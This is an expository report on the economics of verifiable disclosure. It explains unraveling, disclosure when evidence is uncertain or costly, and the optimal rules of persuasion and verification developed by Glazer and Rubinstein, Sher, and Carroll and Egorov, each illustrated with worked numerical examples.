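# Verifiable disclosure: when a decision-maker gains from the power to compel, restrict or commit to what is examined

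## What is verifiable disclosure, and why does silence count against the sender?

Verifiable disclosure is a topic in game theory and the economics of information. It concerns someone who wants a favourable decision, knows more than the person deciding, and can prove part of what he knows. For example, a manager chooses which figures to show investors, and a lawyer chooses which documents to put before a judge. Neither can forge a document, but either can withhold one. Theorists call the informed party the sender and the decision-maker the receiver. This report refers to the sender as "he" and the receiver as "she".

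Proof matters here because claims alone convey little. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) opens with the question of whether someone deserves a raise, to which nearly everyone answers yes. Economists call such claims cheap talk because anyone can make them freely and they prove nothing. Cheap talk can carry information when different senders want different decisions, because the request itself then reveals something. When every sender wants the same decision whatever the facts, they will all say whatever would get it, so what they say conveys nothing. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason evidence needs a theory of its own.

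### The game

The game begins when chance draws the sender's type, which is what he privately knows and the evidence he holds. The receiver knows only how likely each type is. The sender then shows some of his evidence, or none. The receiver sees what he has shown, revises her beliefs and chooses an action.

The models give each type t a set M(t) of messages he can send, so that a sender may be able to prove what is true but cannot forge proof of what is false. A message proves only that the sender is one of the types who could have sent it. Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with a piano. Someone who can play may perform a sonata or bang on the keys, while someone who cannot play may only bang. The sonata proves that he can play, but banging proves nothing because either person could have done it. A sender may therefore be able to prove a fact when it is true but unable to prove the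 opposite when it is false. This asymmetry matters a good deal for what silence means.

Most models also let the sender show all his evidence at once, an assumption known as normality. The assumption fails for a pianist who plays both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece, because no single piece proves that he can play both.

In the simplest version, the receiver estimates a number, such as the value of a firm, and her loss is the square of the gap between her estimate and the truth. Her best estimate is the average value across the types she still thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. The sender wants that estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the truth is. In equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best it can do given the other's, and the receiver updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule where it applies. Her beliefs must also be consistent with the evidence,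 even if she didn't expect to see it. For example, after hearing a performer play a sonata, she cannot believe that the performer is unable to play, even if she had expected nobody to perform it.

So far the receiver has no power except to respond, after the fact, to whatever the sender chose to show. She might have three more:

- She might be able to commit, that is, to announce a decision rule (a plan fixing her response to each possible message) before the sender acts, and to keep to it afterwards even when she would rather not.
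- She might be able to choose or limit what is examined, by picking the items she will check or by restricting what the sender may put in front of her.
- She might be able to compel disclosure, by enforcing a duty on the sender to show the evidence he holds.

The value of any of these powers depends on how much the decision-maker would learn without it. The classical answer, from two 1981 papers, is that she would learn everything.

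### Unraveling

Suppose a seller has a product of quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. He knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects.

If every seller keeps quiet, silence carries no information, and the buyer pays the overall average, 2.5. But sellers of quality 3 and 4 do better by proving their quality and receiving 3 and 4. Once they do, only sellers of quality 1 and 2 are silent, so the buyer pays 1.5 for silence. The seller of quality 2 then does better by proving his quality and receiving 2. That leaves only the seller of quality 1 silent, so the buyer pays 1 for silence. The seller of quality 1 receives 1 whether or not he discloses, and the buyer identifies him either way.

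Economists call this argument unraveling. Its steps are stages in the reasoning of two people who can each follow the other's thinking, not events in time, and only the last step is an equilibrium.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, allowed the seller to be vague as well as silent. His example is a box of apples whose size shows that it holds at most 100. The seller may not lie about the number, but he may leave the box unlabelled or write that it holds at least six. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Grossman stressed that buyers need no experience with the seller to work this out, only to ask which seller would profit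 from saying what this one has said. The result therefore covers a monopolist with a brand-new product, where one would most expect buyers to be misled.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model where a salesman paid on commission can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about his product, and a buyer decides how many units to buy. His short proof does not need the step-by-step argument. Any salesman can reveal everything, so in equilibrium no salesman leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the quality than full revelation would give. The buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so across all possible cases their mean must equal the mean of the estimates she would form if she saw all the data. If no estimate is too low and the average is right, none can be too high. In the four-quality example, each seller receives at least his true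 quality, and the payments and qualities both average 2.5, so each seller receives exactly what his product is worth.

Milgrom's definition of equilibrium requires the buyer to act in her own interest after any report, expected or not. Without this requirement, she could decide beforehand to ignore every report and always order the same amount. The salesman would then have no reason to report anything, and neither would have a reason to change. Milgrom excluded this outcome as unnatural because the buyer would be ignoring precise information that would otherwise change her order.

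### The sceptical receiver

The equilibrium depends on how the receiver reads an incomplete report. She assumes that any message came from the lowest type who could have sent it, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". The sender therefore gains by ruling out every type below his own. He could also rule out higher types, but that would not help him. He cannot rule out his true type, because his evidence is genuine. So he proves that his quality is at least a certain level, and she correctly infers that it is exactly that level.

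In equilibrium the receiver's scepticism is accurate, though it can sound like hostility or a bargaining pose. She pays 1 for an unlabelled product and gets a product worth 1, so she would overpay if she gave more.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker may not need interested parties on both sides to bring out all the relevant facts, contrary to the conventional view, if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and what the interested party wants. If she does not know that a safety test exists, she will not notice its absence, and if she does not know which way the sender is pushing, she cannot tell which end of the range is "the worst".

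If all this holds, her expected loss is zero, so none of the three powers can benefit her. Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free and buyers can check it, a law against lying is enough, and also requiring sellers to disclose adds nothing.

### What the argument needs

The conclusion is very strong, and each assumption behind it does real work.

The facts have to be checkable at little cost. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's unverifiable claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. He argued that when a product's quality is too costly to describe or verify, but buyers can observe whether it breaks down, the seller can offer a full warranty against breakdown. Buyers will take anything less as a sign that the seller has something to hide.

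Showing the evidence must also be free, and the receiver must know that the sender has it. Milgrom acknowledged that the second condition is demanding, since his model in effect assumes that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested, but did not pursue, an alternative in which the number of pieces of data is random and unverifiable.

The remaining assumption is about preferences. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang observe in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) that unraveling works because, in every group of types who send the same message, at least one would strictly prefer to be known for what he is. Game theorists call such grouping pooling, since the receiver must treat all the types in the group alike. A pool can last when none of its members wants to leave it. In the paper's leading case, a buyer can prove to a monopolist how much he values a good before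 the monopolist sets a price. Proving his exact value gains the buyer nothing, because the monopolist would charge him exactly that much. The equilibria of this game range from full disclosure to none.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives a sharper example. A centrist incumbent who cares only about staying in office learns whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better, each being equally likely. He can reveal this or keep quiet. The voter gets 1 from the right challenger, 0 from the wrong one, and a safe 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If she learns which challenger is right, she elects that challenger, so the incumbent always prefers her not to know. There is an equilibrium in which she learns everything, but it requires her to read silence as evidence for one particular side, with a probability of at least 0.9. Gieczewski and Titova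 find this implausible, which seems right. Scepticism needs a worst type to which she can attribute silence, and neither type is worse here. Both have the same reason to keep quiet, so silence should leave her at even odds, and she should re-elect the incumbent.

### When silence may be innocent

The assumption that fails most often in practice is probably that the receiver knows what evidence the sender has. Investors do not know whether managers have finished an internal forecast, and a dean does not know whether a professor has heard back from a journal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price but reveal no business secret that could affect the firm's future earnings. In his model, the manager sometimes has nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Economists call this uncertain evidence,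 or Dye evidence.

Hart and colleagues offer a simple version. A dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. With probability one half the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average. With probability one quarter he can prove good news that makes him worth 90, and with probability one quarter he can prove bad news that makes him worth 30. The professor with good news shows it and gets 90. A professor who hides bad news looks just like one who has no evidence, so the dean pays every silent professor 50, the average worth of the two groups weighted by size. The professor with bad news gains 20 by hiding it, so he does, and unraveling stops after one step. The professor with no evidence is paid 50 although he is worth 60.

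The same thing happens when the value can be any number, and in one case the answer comes out in closed form. Let the value v be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability q the sender holds proof of v, and otherwise he has nothing. Let t stand for the receiver's estimate when she sees no evidence. A sender with proof shows it if v is above t and hides it if v is below t, so t is also the disclosure threshold. The silent senders are then of two sorts. Those with nothing to show have weight 1−q and an average value of 1/2, and those who are hiding something have weight qt and an average value of t/2. Her estimate has to be the average over both:

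t = [(1−q)·(1/2) + qt·(t/2)] / [(1−q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1−q)t − (1−q) = 0. Write s for √(1−q), so that q = 1−s². The positive root is (s−s²)/(1−s²), which simplifies to

t = s/(1+s)

For q = 3/4, s is 1/2 and the threshold is 1/3. The unraveling starts with everyone silent, when the estimate for a silent sender is 0.5. Senders who can prove more than 0.5 come forward, and the estimate for the rest drops to 0.35. Those between 0.35 and 0.5 then come forward, and it drops to about 0.3335. Further steps hardly change it, and it settles at 1/3. It doesn't fall to the lowest quality, as it did in the four-quality example, because some of the silent senders have nothing to show.

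Her loss at the threshold is easy to compute. Half the time the sender shows proof and she makes no error. A quarter of the time he has nothing. The value could then be anything from 0 to 1 while she estimates 1/3, and the average squared gap is 1/9. In the remaining quarter (three quarters times one third) he is hiding a value between 0 and 1/3, and the average squared gap is 1/27. Her expected loss is therefore

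(1/4)·(1/9) + (1/4)·(1/27) = 1/36 + 1/108 = 1/27

That figure lies between two benchmarks. If no sender ever showed anything, she would always estimate 1/2 and lose 1/12. If every sender with proof showed it, she would err only with the quarter of senders who are uninformed and lose 1/48. Voluntary disclosure closes roughly three quarters of the gap between these losses. Her extra powers might close the rest, but Hart and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of games including this one, committing to a decision rule closes none of it.

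The general equation for the threshold comes from Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, who also corrected Dye's analysis. In the notation used here it is

(1−q)·(E[v] − t) = q·∫F(x)dx, with the integral running from the lowest value up to t

where F is the distribution of values. The left side is what the senders with no evidence lose because the receiver lumps them in with the hiders. The integral is the average amount by which hidden values fall short of t, so the right side is what the hiders gain. The two must balance, since the receiver's estimate for the whole silent group is right on average. With q = 3/4 and uniform values, both sides equal 1/24. The solution exists and is unique whatever the distribution, and Ben-Porath and colleagues call this "remarkable". It also has a neat property. Of all the cut-offs the senders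 might use, the equilibrium one makes the receiver's estimate after silence as low as it can be. Any other cut-off either leaves someone above the average in the silent group or takes someone below the average out of it, and both raise the average.

So the receiver is still sceptical, but only partly. Silence lowers her estimate from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas a fully sceptical receiver would lower hers to 0.

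The outcome approaches full unraveling slowly as the sender becomes more likely to have evidence. In the uniform case, s is both the probability that the decision-maker sees nothing and the share of silent senders who have no evidence. For any q, the loss is t²/3.

| Chance that the sender has proof (q) | Chance of silence (s) | Threshold (t) | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.0833 |
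| 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.414 | 0.0572 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.0370 |
| 0.96 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.0093 |
| 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.0028 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for 0.99, the sender lacks evidence only one time in a hundred but is silent one time in ten, so nine out of ten silent senders are hiding something. The small chance that a sender has no evidence lets many more senders hide what they have. The losses are still small, because everything hidden lies in the bottom eleventh of the range.

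Jung and Kwon also noticed that withholding can come to light. Suppose, in the example with q = 3/4, that a manager knows the value is 0.2 and keeps quiet. Investors then unexpectedly learn from an outside source that the value is at most 1/3. Every informed manager in that range had been silent, so informed managers still outnumber uninformed ones three to one among the silent. The problem is therefore the same as before, scaled down to the interval from 0 to 1/3, and the new threshold is 1/9. The manager with 0.2 now gains by showing his proof, because 0.2 is higher than investors would assume if he stayed silent. If he could not have learned the value in the meantime, his disclosure also shows that he had been withholding it.

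The survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues describes a well-known 2003 application by Hyun Song Shin. A firm has several projects, each of which succeeds or fails, and at random moments its manager receives proof of how one of them turned out. He announces successes at once and never announces failures. The share price therefore falls the longer he stays silent, as investors grow more confident that he is withholding bad news. As a result, a success announced late raises the price by more than the same success announced early.

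A decision-maker may be unsure how much evidence the sender has, not only whether the sender has any. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers hedge funds that trade on internal capital before they open to outsiders. A fund then shows investors its recent record, but they don't know when trading started, so they can't tell whether the fund has left out poor early weeks. Jiang finds that, as in Dye's model, some evidence stays hidden when the amount is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that there is no more.

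### When showing the evidence is costly

A second standard obstacle is the cost of disclosure, which Jovanovic and Verrecchia introduced into the theory in the early 1980s. An audit costs money, and a published result may help a competitor. Even though the receiver knows that the sender has the evidence, a sender with middling news may not find disclosure worthwhile.

Suppose the value is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the sender always has proof and showing it costs him c. A sender whose value is exactly at the threshold t is indifferent between disclosing, which gives him t−c, and staying silent, which gives him t/2, the average of the values below t. So t = 2c. With a cost of 1/6 the threshold is 1/3, the same as in the uncertain-evidence example, but the receiver is far better off. She now knows that a silent sender's value is below 1/3, so she estimates it at 1/6, and her expected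 loss is 1/324, a twelfth of the earlier figure. The senders bear the cost of disclosure, with two thirds of them paying 1/6 to prove their value. Once the cost reaches 1/2, nobody discloses.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats costly disclosure and uncertain evidence as cases of a disclosure cost that the sender knows and the receiver has to guess. If the cost is always the same number, the result is the Jovanovic and Verrecchia model. If it is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's model, since having no evidence is equivalent to facing an infinite cost. The paper also shows that a disclosure cost does not always lead to withholding, contrary to a common claim. With a fixed cost c, a group of senders below a threshold can stay silent only if the best of them is no more than c above the group's average. When outcomes are uniformly distributed, that gap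 shrinks to zero as the threshold falls, so some group always meets the condition. When very bad outcomes are common enough, the average below any threshold may be more than c below it. The best silent sender then always prefers to disclose, so unraveling occurs despite the cost.

### When the receiver has few actions

In all the examples so far, a slightly better impression got the sender a slightly better response. But many receivers can only choose between two actions, such as hiring or not hiring, or convicting or acquitting.

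In the example with four qualities, the receiver could instead be an employer who either hires a worker at a fixed wage of 2.2 or turns him away. The average quality is 2.5, so if no worker proves anything, she hires everyone. The worker of quality 4 could prove his quality, but he already has the job, and proof would not get him a better one. Nobody has a reason to disclose, so unraveling never starts. The employer gains 0.3 on average. If she had known the qualities, she would have hired only the 3s and 4s and gained 0.65 on average.

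The fully revealing equilibrium still exists. If the receiver treats silence as a sign of quality 1 and rejects anyone who stays silent, the 3s and 4s will produce their proof. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the theory as it stands does not determine which will occur. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show which outcomes can arise when the receiver has finitely many actions. An outcome in which she responds to each type with a single action can arise if every type does at least as well as he would by revealing everything, and if she is willing to take each action given the types who lead her to it.

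When the buyer has three possible actions, a pool can combine high and low qualities while leaving out those in between. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose product quality is uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer buys nothing if she expects quality below 1/2, the product alone from 1/2, and a bundle of the product and an add-on from 3/4. If only the bundle earns the seller a profit, his best equilibrium pools every quality above 1/2. The average is 3/4, just enough for her to buy the bundle, though with full knowledge she would buy it for only half of those qualities. If the product alone earns half as much as the bundle, then in his best equilibrium he sells the product alone at qualities from 5/16 to 11/16. He sells the bundle at qualities above 11/16 and also at those between 1/4 and 5/16, since the average of these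 two groups together is still 3/4. Sellers with the best products have no reason to reveal their quality, because doing so would sell at most the bundle.

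## If only part of the evidence can be examined, what should the receiver look at?

In the examples so far, a sender with proof could show the receiver all of it. Often she has time to examine only some of the evidence. An employer may be able to call only one of a candidate's former bosses, and a judge may have time to investigate only one of two witnesses. Whatever the sender shows, a less deserving sender might have been able to show the same thing. The receiver will therefore sometimes decide wrongly, even if she knows that the sender holds every relevant fact.

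The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein worked out what the receiver should do in two papers, which differ in who picks the evidence. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), the sender claims whatever he likes, and the receiver then checks one fact of her choosing. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), the sender chooses the evidence, up to a limit, and the receiver then responds to it.

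In both models she either accepts or rejects his request, and he always wants her to accept. His request is justified if she would accept it knowing everything he knows. She commits to a decision rule, and the best rule is the one that gives her the lowest probability of a wrong decision, called her error. (The best rules in both papers also turn out to be credible, so she would follow them without commitment.)

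### One fact out of two

Suppose a candidate has held two jobs. Let x be the share of people who would have done worse than he did in the first job, and y the share who would have done worse in the second. x and y are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer wants to hire him if he is at least average overall, meaning that x + y is at least 1. She has time to call only one of his former bosses.

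If she ignores what the candidate says, her best option is to find out x and hire him if it is at least 1/2. She then wrongly hires people with a high x and a very low y, and wrongly rejects people with a low x and a very high y. Each group makes up 1/8 of all candidates, so her error is 1/4.

She does better by letting the candidate name the job she asks about and hiring him if his score on it is above z. If z is at least 1/2, she wrongly rejects justified candidates whose scores are both below z, who are (2z−1)²/2 of all candidates. She also wrongly hires unjustified candidates with one score above z, who are (1−z)² of all candidates. The total error is smallest at z = 2/3, where it equals 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6.

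With a bar of 1/2 she would err with probability 1/4, so she would gain nothing by letting him choose. The bar has to be higher because he shows her his better score. If she had picked a job at random and found a score of 0.6, he would be worth hiring with probability 0.6. If he picked the job, she knows that his other score lies between 0 and 0.6. He is worth hiring only if that score is at least 0.4, and the chance of that is one in three. The chance reaches one half when the score he shows is 2/3.

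### Why she cannot do better

She could try many other rules, such as asking for both scores and checking one at random, setting different bars for different claims, or sometimes rejecting him without checking. Glazer and Rubinstein use a result they call the L-principle to show that none of these would bring her error below 1/6.

Take a justified type with scores (x, y). Take also two unjustified types who could each pass for him on one score: (x, y′), who shares his x, and (x′, y), who shares his y. On a chart of the two scores, these three types form a rotated letter L. Now consider the claim that serves the justified type best, and everything the receiver might do after hearing it:

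- If she rejects him, she makes an error on (x, y).
- If she accepts without checking, both unjustified types could make the same claim and get in.
- If she checks x and accepts, (x, y′) could make the same claim and get in.
- If she checks y and accepts, (x′, y) could do so.

Every response therefore produces an error on at least one of the three types. If she picks her response at random, this is true of each response she might draw, so the probabilities of error on the three types must add up to at least 1.

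We can apply this to the candidates by finding many such trios that do not overlap. The justified candidates whose scores are both below 2/3 fill a triangle on the chart with an area of 1/18. Each forms a trio with the candidate who has the same x and a y lower by 1/3, and the candidate who has the same y and an x lower by 1/3. These two are unjustified, because the original scores add up to less than 4/3. For example, (0.6, 0.5) goes with roughly (0.6, 0.17) and (0.27, 0.5). The errors in each trio sum to at least 1, so these trios contribute at least 1/18 to the receiver's total error.

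A second family starts from candidates with x above 2/3, y above 1/3 and a total below 4/3. These candidates fill another triangle of area 1/18. Each forms a trio with the candidate whose y is lower by 1/3 and the candidate whose x is lower by 2/3. Swapping the roles of x and y gives a third family. No candidate appears in more than one trio, so any rule has an error of at least 3/18, or 1/6, and the bar of 2/3 achieves that.

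### Checking at random

In the hiring example the receiver always checks the score the candidate offers. In other problems she should leave him guessing.

Suppose a lawyer argues that a judge should release his client because two witnesses contradict each other. Each witness names one of three times, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The witnesses disagree in six of them, and in those cases the request is justified. The judge can investigate only one witness, and learning what that witness said does not help on its own, because the other may or may not have said the same.

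Without randomness, her best rule is to release the client if the lawyer can point to a witness who named a time other than, say, one o'clock. This releases the client whenever the witnesses disagree, because at least one of them must have named another time. It also releases the client when both said two o'clock or both said three o'clock, so she is wrong in 2 of the 9 combinations. To be wrong in only 1, she would have to correctly reject at least two of the three matching cases, say when both said two and when both said three. But then neither "two" nor "three" from either witness could persuade her, so she would wrongly reject both combinations in which one witness said two and the other said three.

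The judge does better by asking the lawyer what each witness said and then tossing a coin to decide which one to investigate. If that witness confirms the lawyer's account, she releases the client. A truthful lawyer with a justified request always succeeds. If both witnesses said one o'clock, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge catches him half the time. She is therefore wrong half the time in the three combinations where the witnesses agree, which makes 1.5 expected mistakes across the 9 combinations. The L-principle shows that no rule can do better. Each pair of matching cases forms an L with a case of disagreement, and adding up the three resulting inequalities gives a minimum of 1.5.

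Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the coin toss keeps the lawyer from knowing which witness the judge will investigate. If he knew, he could say anything about the other, and that part of his account would be worthless. Because he doesn't know, he has to give an account of both that would survive a check, so the judge also learns something about the witness she doesn't investigate.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are two facts and finitely many types, the receiver always has a best rule that uses no randomness beyond one toss of a fair coin. Under this rule, she rejects the request if the sender admits it is unjustified. If he claims a type for which it is justified, she tosses the coin. The rule assigns each side of the coin one of three actions, which are to check the first fact, check the second fact, or reject the request. Both sides may have the same action, in which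 case the coin makes no difference.

Randomizing did not help in the hiring problem because higher scores always strengthened the candidate's case and any average of two unjustified candidates was itself unjustified. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a fixed bar for each score is optimal when both conditions hold and every pair of scores is equally likely. With three facts, however, randomizing can help. Suppose each fact is independently good or bad with equal chance, the request is justified if at least two are good, and the receiver can check only one. She should ask the sender to name two good facts and check one of them at random. Only a sender with exactly one good fact can fool her, and he succeeds half the time. She therefore makes an expected 1.5 mistakes across the eight possible combinations of facts, compared with at least 2 without randomizing.

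#### The worst case

When there are two facts and the receiver can check only one, her probability of error under the best rule is at most 1/3. Let d be the probability that the request is justified. If she rejects everyone, she is wrong with probability d. If she instead asks for both facts and checks one at random, she always accepts justified senders who tell the truth. An unjustified sender must misreport at least one fact, so she accepts him at most half the time, and her error is at most (1−d)/2. Rejecting everyone therefore keeps her error within 1/3 when d is 1/3 or less, and random checking does so when d is larger.

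The lawyer's problem reaches this limit when it is reversed, so that he must convince the judge that the two witnesses agree. His request is now justified in three of the nine combinations, and if the judge rejects every request, she is wrong in exactly those three. The nine combinations split into three separate L's, each made up of one matching case and two mismatched ones, so no rule gives her fewer than three mistakes. With three possible times, it is harder to establish from one look that two things match than that they differ, and the judge's error is twice as large.

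The same arithmetic gives a weaker guarantee with more facts, because a sender who lies about one of n facts escapes a single random check with probability (n−1)/n. The guarantee is 2/5 with three facts and approaches 1/2 as n grows.

These comparisons all consider only the receiver's interests, but two rules that are equally good for her can give the sender very different chances of success. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, there are two facts, each with a value from 1 to 5, and the request is justified when the values add up to 6, 8 or 10. The receiver makes 8 mistakes out of 25 whether she insists on seeing a 5 or checks a fact at random. The sender gets his way with probability 9/25 under the first rule and 17/25 under the second.

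### When the sender chooses what to show

In the 2006 model, the sender chooses what to show and the receiver asks no questions. The receiver's rule sets the probability that she accepts after seeing the sender's evidence.

Glazer and Rubinstein begin with a ten-person election. Someone who knows all ten voters' views names three who support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, a listener would probably take the three as representative and expect A to win. But if the speaker is trying to convince her that A will win, she should suspect that he picked out A's supporters, so the same true statement is weak evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein ask which statements should persuade a listener in that position, and their answer is sometimes odd.

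Suppose there are five facts, and each supports the sender's case with probability one half, independently of the others. The receiver wants to accept if at least three support it. The sender has time to show two supporting facts. There are 32 equally likely types of sender.

The receiver makes fewer errors if she accepts only two neighbouring supporting facts, such as facts 2 and 3, than if she accepts any two. If any two are enough, every justified sender can be accepted, but so can all ten types with exactly two supporting facts, and her error is 10/32. If the two must be neighbours, only four of those ten types can be accepted. She also wrongly rejects one justified type, whose supporting facts are 1, 3 and 5, so her error falls to 5/32.

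Splitting the facts into two groups works better still. The receiver puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and accepts only if the sender shows two supporting facts from the same group. Any sender with three supporting facts has at least two in the same group, so every justified sender is accepted. An unjustified sender is accepted only if he has exactly two supporting facts and both are in the same group. There are four such types, and her error is 4/32.

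So the receiver should turn down a sender who proves facts 3 and 4, even though both support him. If he had a third supporting fact, he could have shown her two from the same group, so she can infer from the mixed pair that he has only two.

No one-shot rule does better. Each type with exactly three supporting facts can show three different pairs, and for each pair there is a type with exactly those two facts who could show it as well. By the L-principle, the errors on these four types add up to at least 1. There are ten such groups of four, and each type with exactly two supporting facts belongs to three of them. Let A be the receiver's total error on the ten types with exactly three supporting facts, and B her total error on the ten types with exactly two. Then

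A + 3B ≥ 10

Without randomness, she is either right or wrong about each type, so A and B are whole numbers and the smallest A + B that satisfies the inequality is 4.

In this model the receiver can randomize only over her final decision, and doing so doesn't help her. Suppose she accepts some evidence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and let p be the lowest such probability in her rule. If at least half of the senders who rely on evidence accepted with probability p are justified, she can raise p to the next-highest probability in her rule, or to 1 if there is none. If fewer than half are justified, she can lower p to 0. Neither change increases her error, and repeating this step removes all the randomness from her rule.

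The grouping is arbitrary. Facts 1, 4 and 5 could just as well have formed the group of three, as long as the sender knew which grouping the receiver was using. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that people might use a distinction that stands out. For example, if the facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, it would be optimal to treat two people of the same sex as more persuasive than a man and a woman, even though sex has no bearing on the question.

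In another of their examples, letting the sender choose what to show does not help the receiver. Three numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the request is justified if at least two are above 1/2, and the sender can show one. An optimal rule is to accept only if he shows the first number and it is above 1/2, so showing 0.9 is no more persuasive than showing 0.6. The receiver's error is 1/4, the same as if she had looked up the first number herself.

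### What questions add

Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, put the two models into one framework. In one version, the sender shows his evidence and the receiver decides. In the other, he claims to be a certain type, the receiver asks for a piece of evidence that type would have, and she accepts only if he produces it. Sher proves that, with a fixed limit on how much evidence the sender can show, a longer or more elaborate conversation would not serve the receiver better than the second version.

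The best one-shot rule and the best rule with questions come from the same optimization problem, except that for the one-shot rule the receiver may not randomize over her questions. If the sender can predict a question, she doesn't need to ask it, because he can provide the answer up front. Asking questions therefore helps her only to the extent that he cannot predict them.

In the five-facts problem, she could ask the sender to name three supporting facts and then demand proof of two of them, chosen at random. A justified sender always passes. A sender with only two supporting facts has to invent a third, so he passes only if she asks for the two he has, which happens one time in three. Her expected number of mistakes is 10/3, the smallest value of A + B that satisfies the inequality above once A and B can be fractions. Her error falls from 0.125 to about 0.104. This rule also treats all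 five facts alike, so she no longer needs arbitrary groups. Sher shows that there is always a best rule with questions that treats equivalent evidence alike, while every best one-shot rule in the five-facts problem treats some equivalent facts differently.

Sher's example has three switches, each on or off with equal chance. The sender's request is justified if an even number are on, including zero, and the sender can show one switch. The receiver's best one-shot rule is to accept anyone who can show a switch that is off. She then wrongly accepts three of the eight equally likely types, those with exactly one switch on, so her error probability is 3/8. If she instead asks for the positions of all three switches and checks one at random, each of the four unjustified types has to lie about at least one switch, and a lie about just one goes undetected with probability 2/3. Her error probability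 falls to 1/3.

| Problem | Error under the best one-shot rule | Error under the best rule with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores add up to at least 1; one shown | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Two witnesses disagree; one shown | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| At least two of three facts are good; one shown | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| At least three of five facts are good; two shown | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| An even number of three switches are on; one shown | 0.375 | 0.333 |

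The switches example also shows a limit of the L-principle. A justified sender has three neighbours who each differ from him in one switch. Whichever switch the receiver asks about, two of the three can answer as he would. The L-principle counts only one of them, so it implies only that her error is at least 1/4. Sher proves that the principle still gives a valid lower bound when the receiver can ask questions. But when the sender can reveal some components of his type, the principle is guaranteed to be exact only if he can reveal all but one.

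Sher also identifies a condition, called foresight, under which questions add nothing. It requires every justified type to have one piece of evidence such that any unjustified type who has it also has every other piece the justified type could offer. For example, an applicant for a job as an interpreter might be able to show a CV, a certificate or a live conversation in the language. If every impostor who could manage the conversation could also produce the papers, the employer will ask for the conversation. The applicant can foresee this and offer it at the start. In the problems with the lawyer and the five facts there is no such piece, because for each thing a justified sender might show, there is a different impostor who could show it too.

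With questions, finding the best rule is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently even when there are many types. Finding the best one-shot rule is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves all large cases quickly, but under foresight this problem can also be solved efficiently.

### Learning everything from one test

The receiver makes errors in these problems partly because only two responses are available. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) studied a receiver who wants to learn the sender's type as precisely as possible and a sender who wants to make the best possible impression. They found that a single check can be enough to reveal the sender's type completely.

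In their leading example, a firm wants to estimate a programmer's total skill, which is the sum of his skills in maths and coding. Each skill is uniform between 0 and 1. He knows both, but the firm can give him only one test. The firm's loss is the squared error of its estimate, which averages 1/6 without a test and 1/12 if the firm picks the test. If the programmer picks, he takes the test he is better at. The firm then knows that his other skill is between 0 and the score it sees, and its average loss falls to 1/24.

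The firm can reduce its loss to zero. It asks the candidate what share of his total skill is maths, p = x/(x+y), and gives him the maths test with probability p and the coding test otherwise. It then infers that his total is x/p if he scores x in maths, or y/(1−p) if he scores y in coding. If he answered honestly, both figures equal his true total.

A candidate with 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding has no reason to lie. His honest answer is 3/4, and the firm then estimates his total at 0.8 whichever test he takes. Suppose he says 1/2 instead. With probability one half he takes the maths test, and the firm credits him with another 0.6 in coding, for a total of 1.2. Otherwise he takes the coding test, and the firm puts his total at 0.4. The average is still 0.8. In general, if he has x in maths and y in coding, the firm's expected estimate of his total after any answer p is p·(x/p) + (1−p)·(y/(1−p)),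 which is x + y.

So in this example he expects the same pay whether he lies or tells the truth. If his pay rises less than proportionally with the firm's estimate, he strictly prefers the truth, because lying replaces a certain estimate with a gamble that has the same average. If his pay rises more than proportionally, he prefers the gamble and the scheme fails.

Carroll and Egorov show that no other probabilities work when only total skill matters. A candidate with x in maths and no coding skill might claim to have both x and y. The firm catches him only if it tests coding. To deter him, the chance of a maths test times (x + y) must be at most x. Likewise, the chance of a coding test times (x + y) must be at most y. The two chances add up to 1, so both conditions must hold with equality, which makes the probabilities x/(x+y) for maths and y/(x+y) for coding. The firm doesn't need to know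 how skills are distributed among candidates. It also doesn't need to commit to these probabilities, since it expects to learn the same thing from either test.

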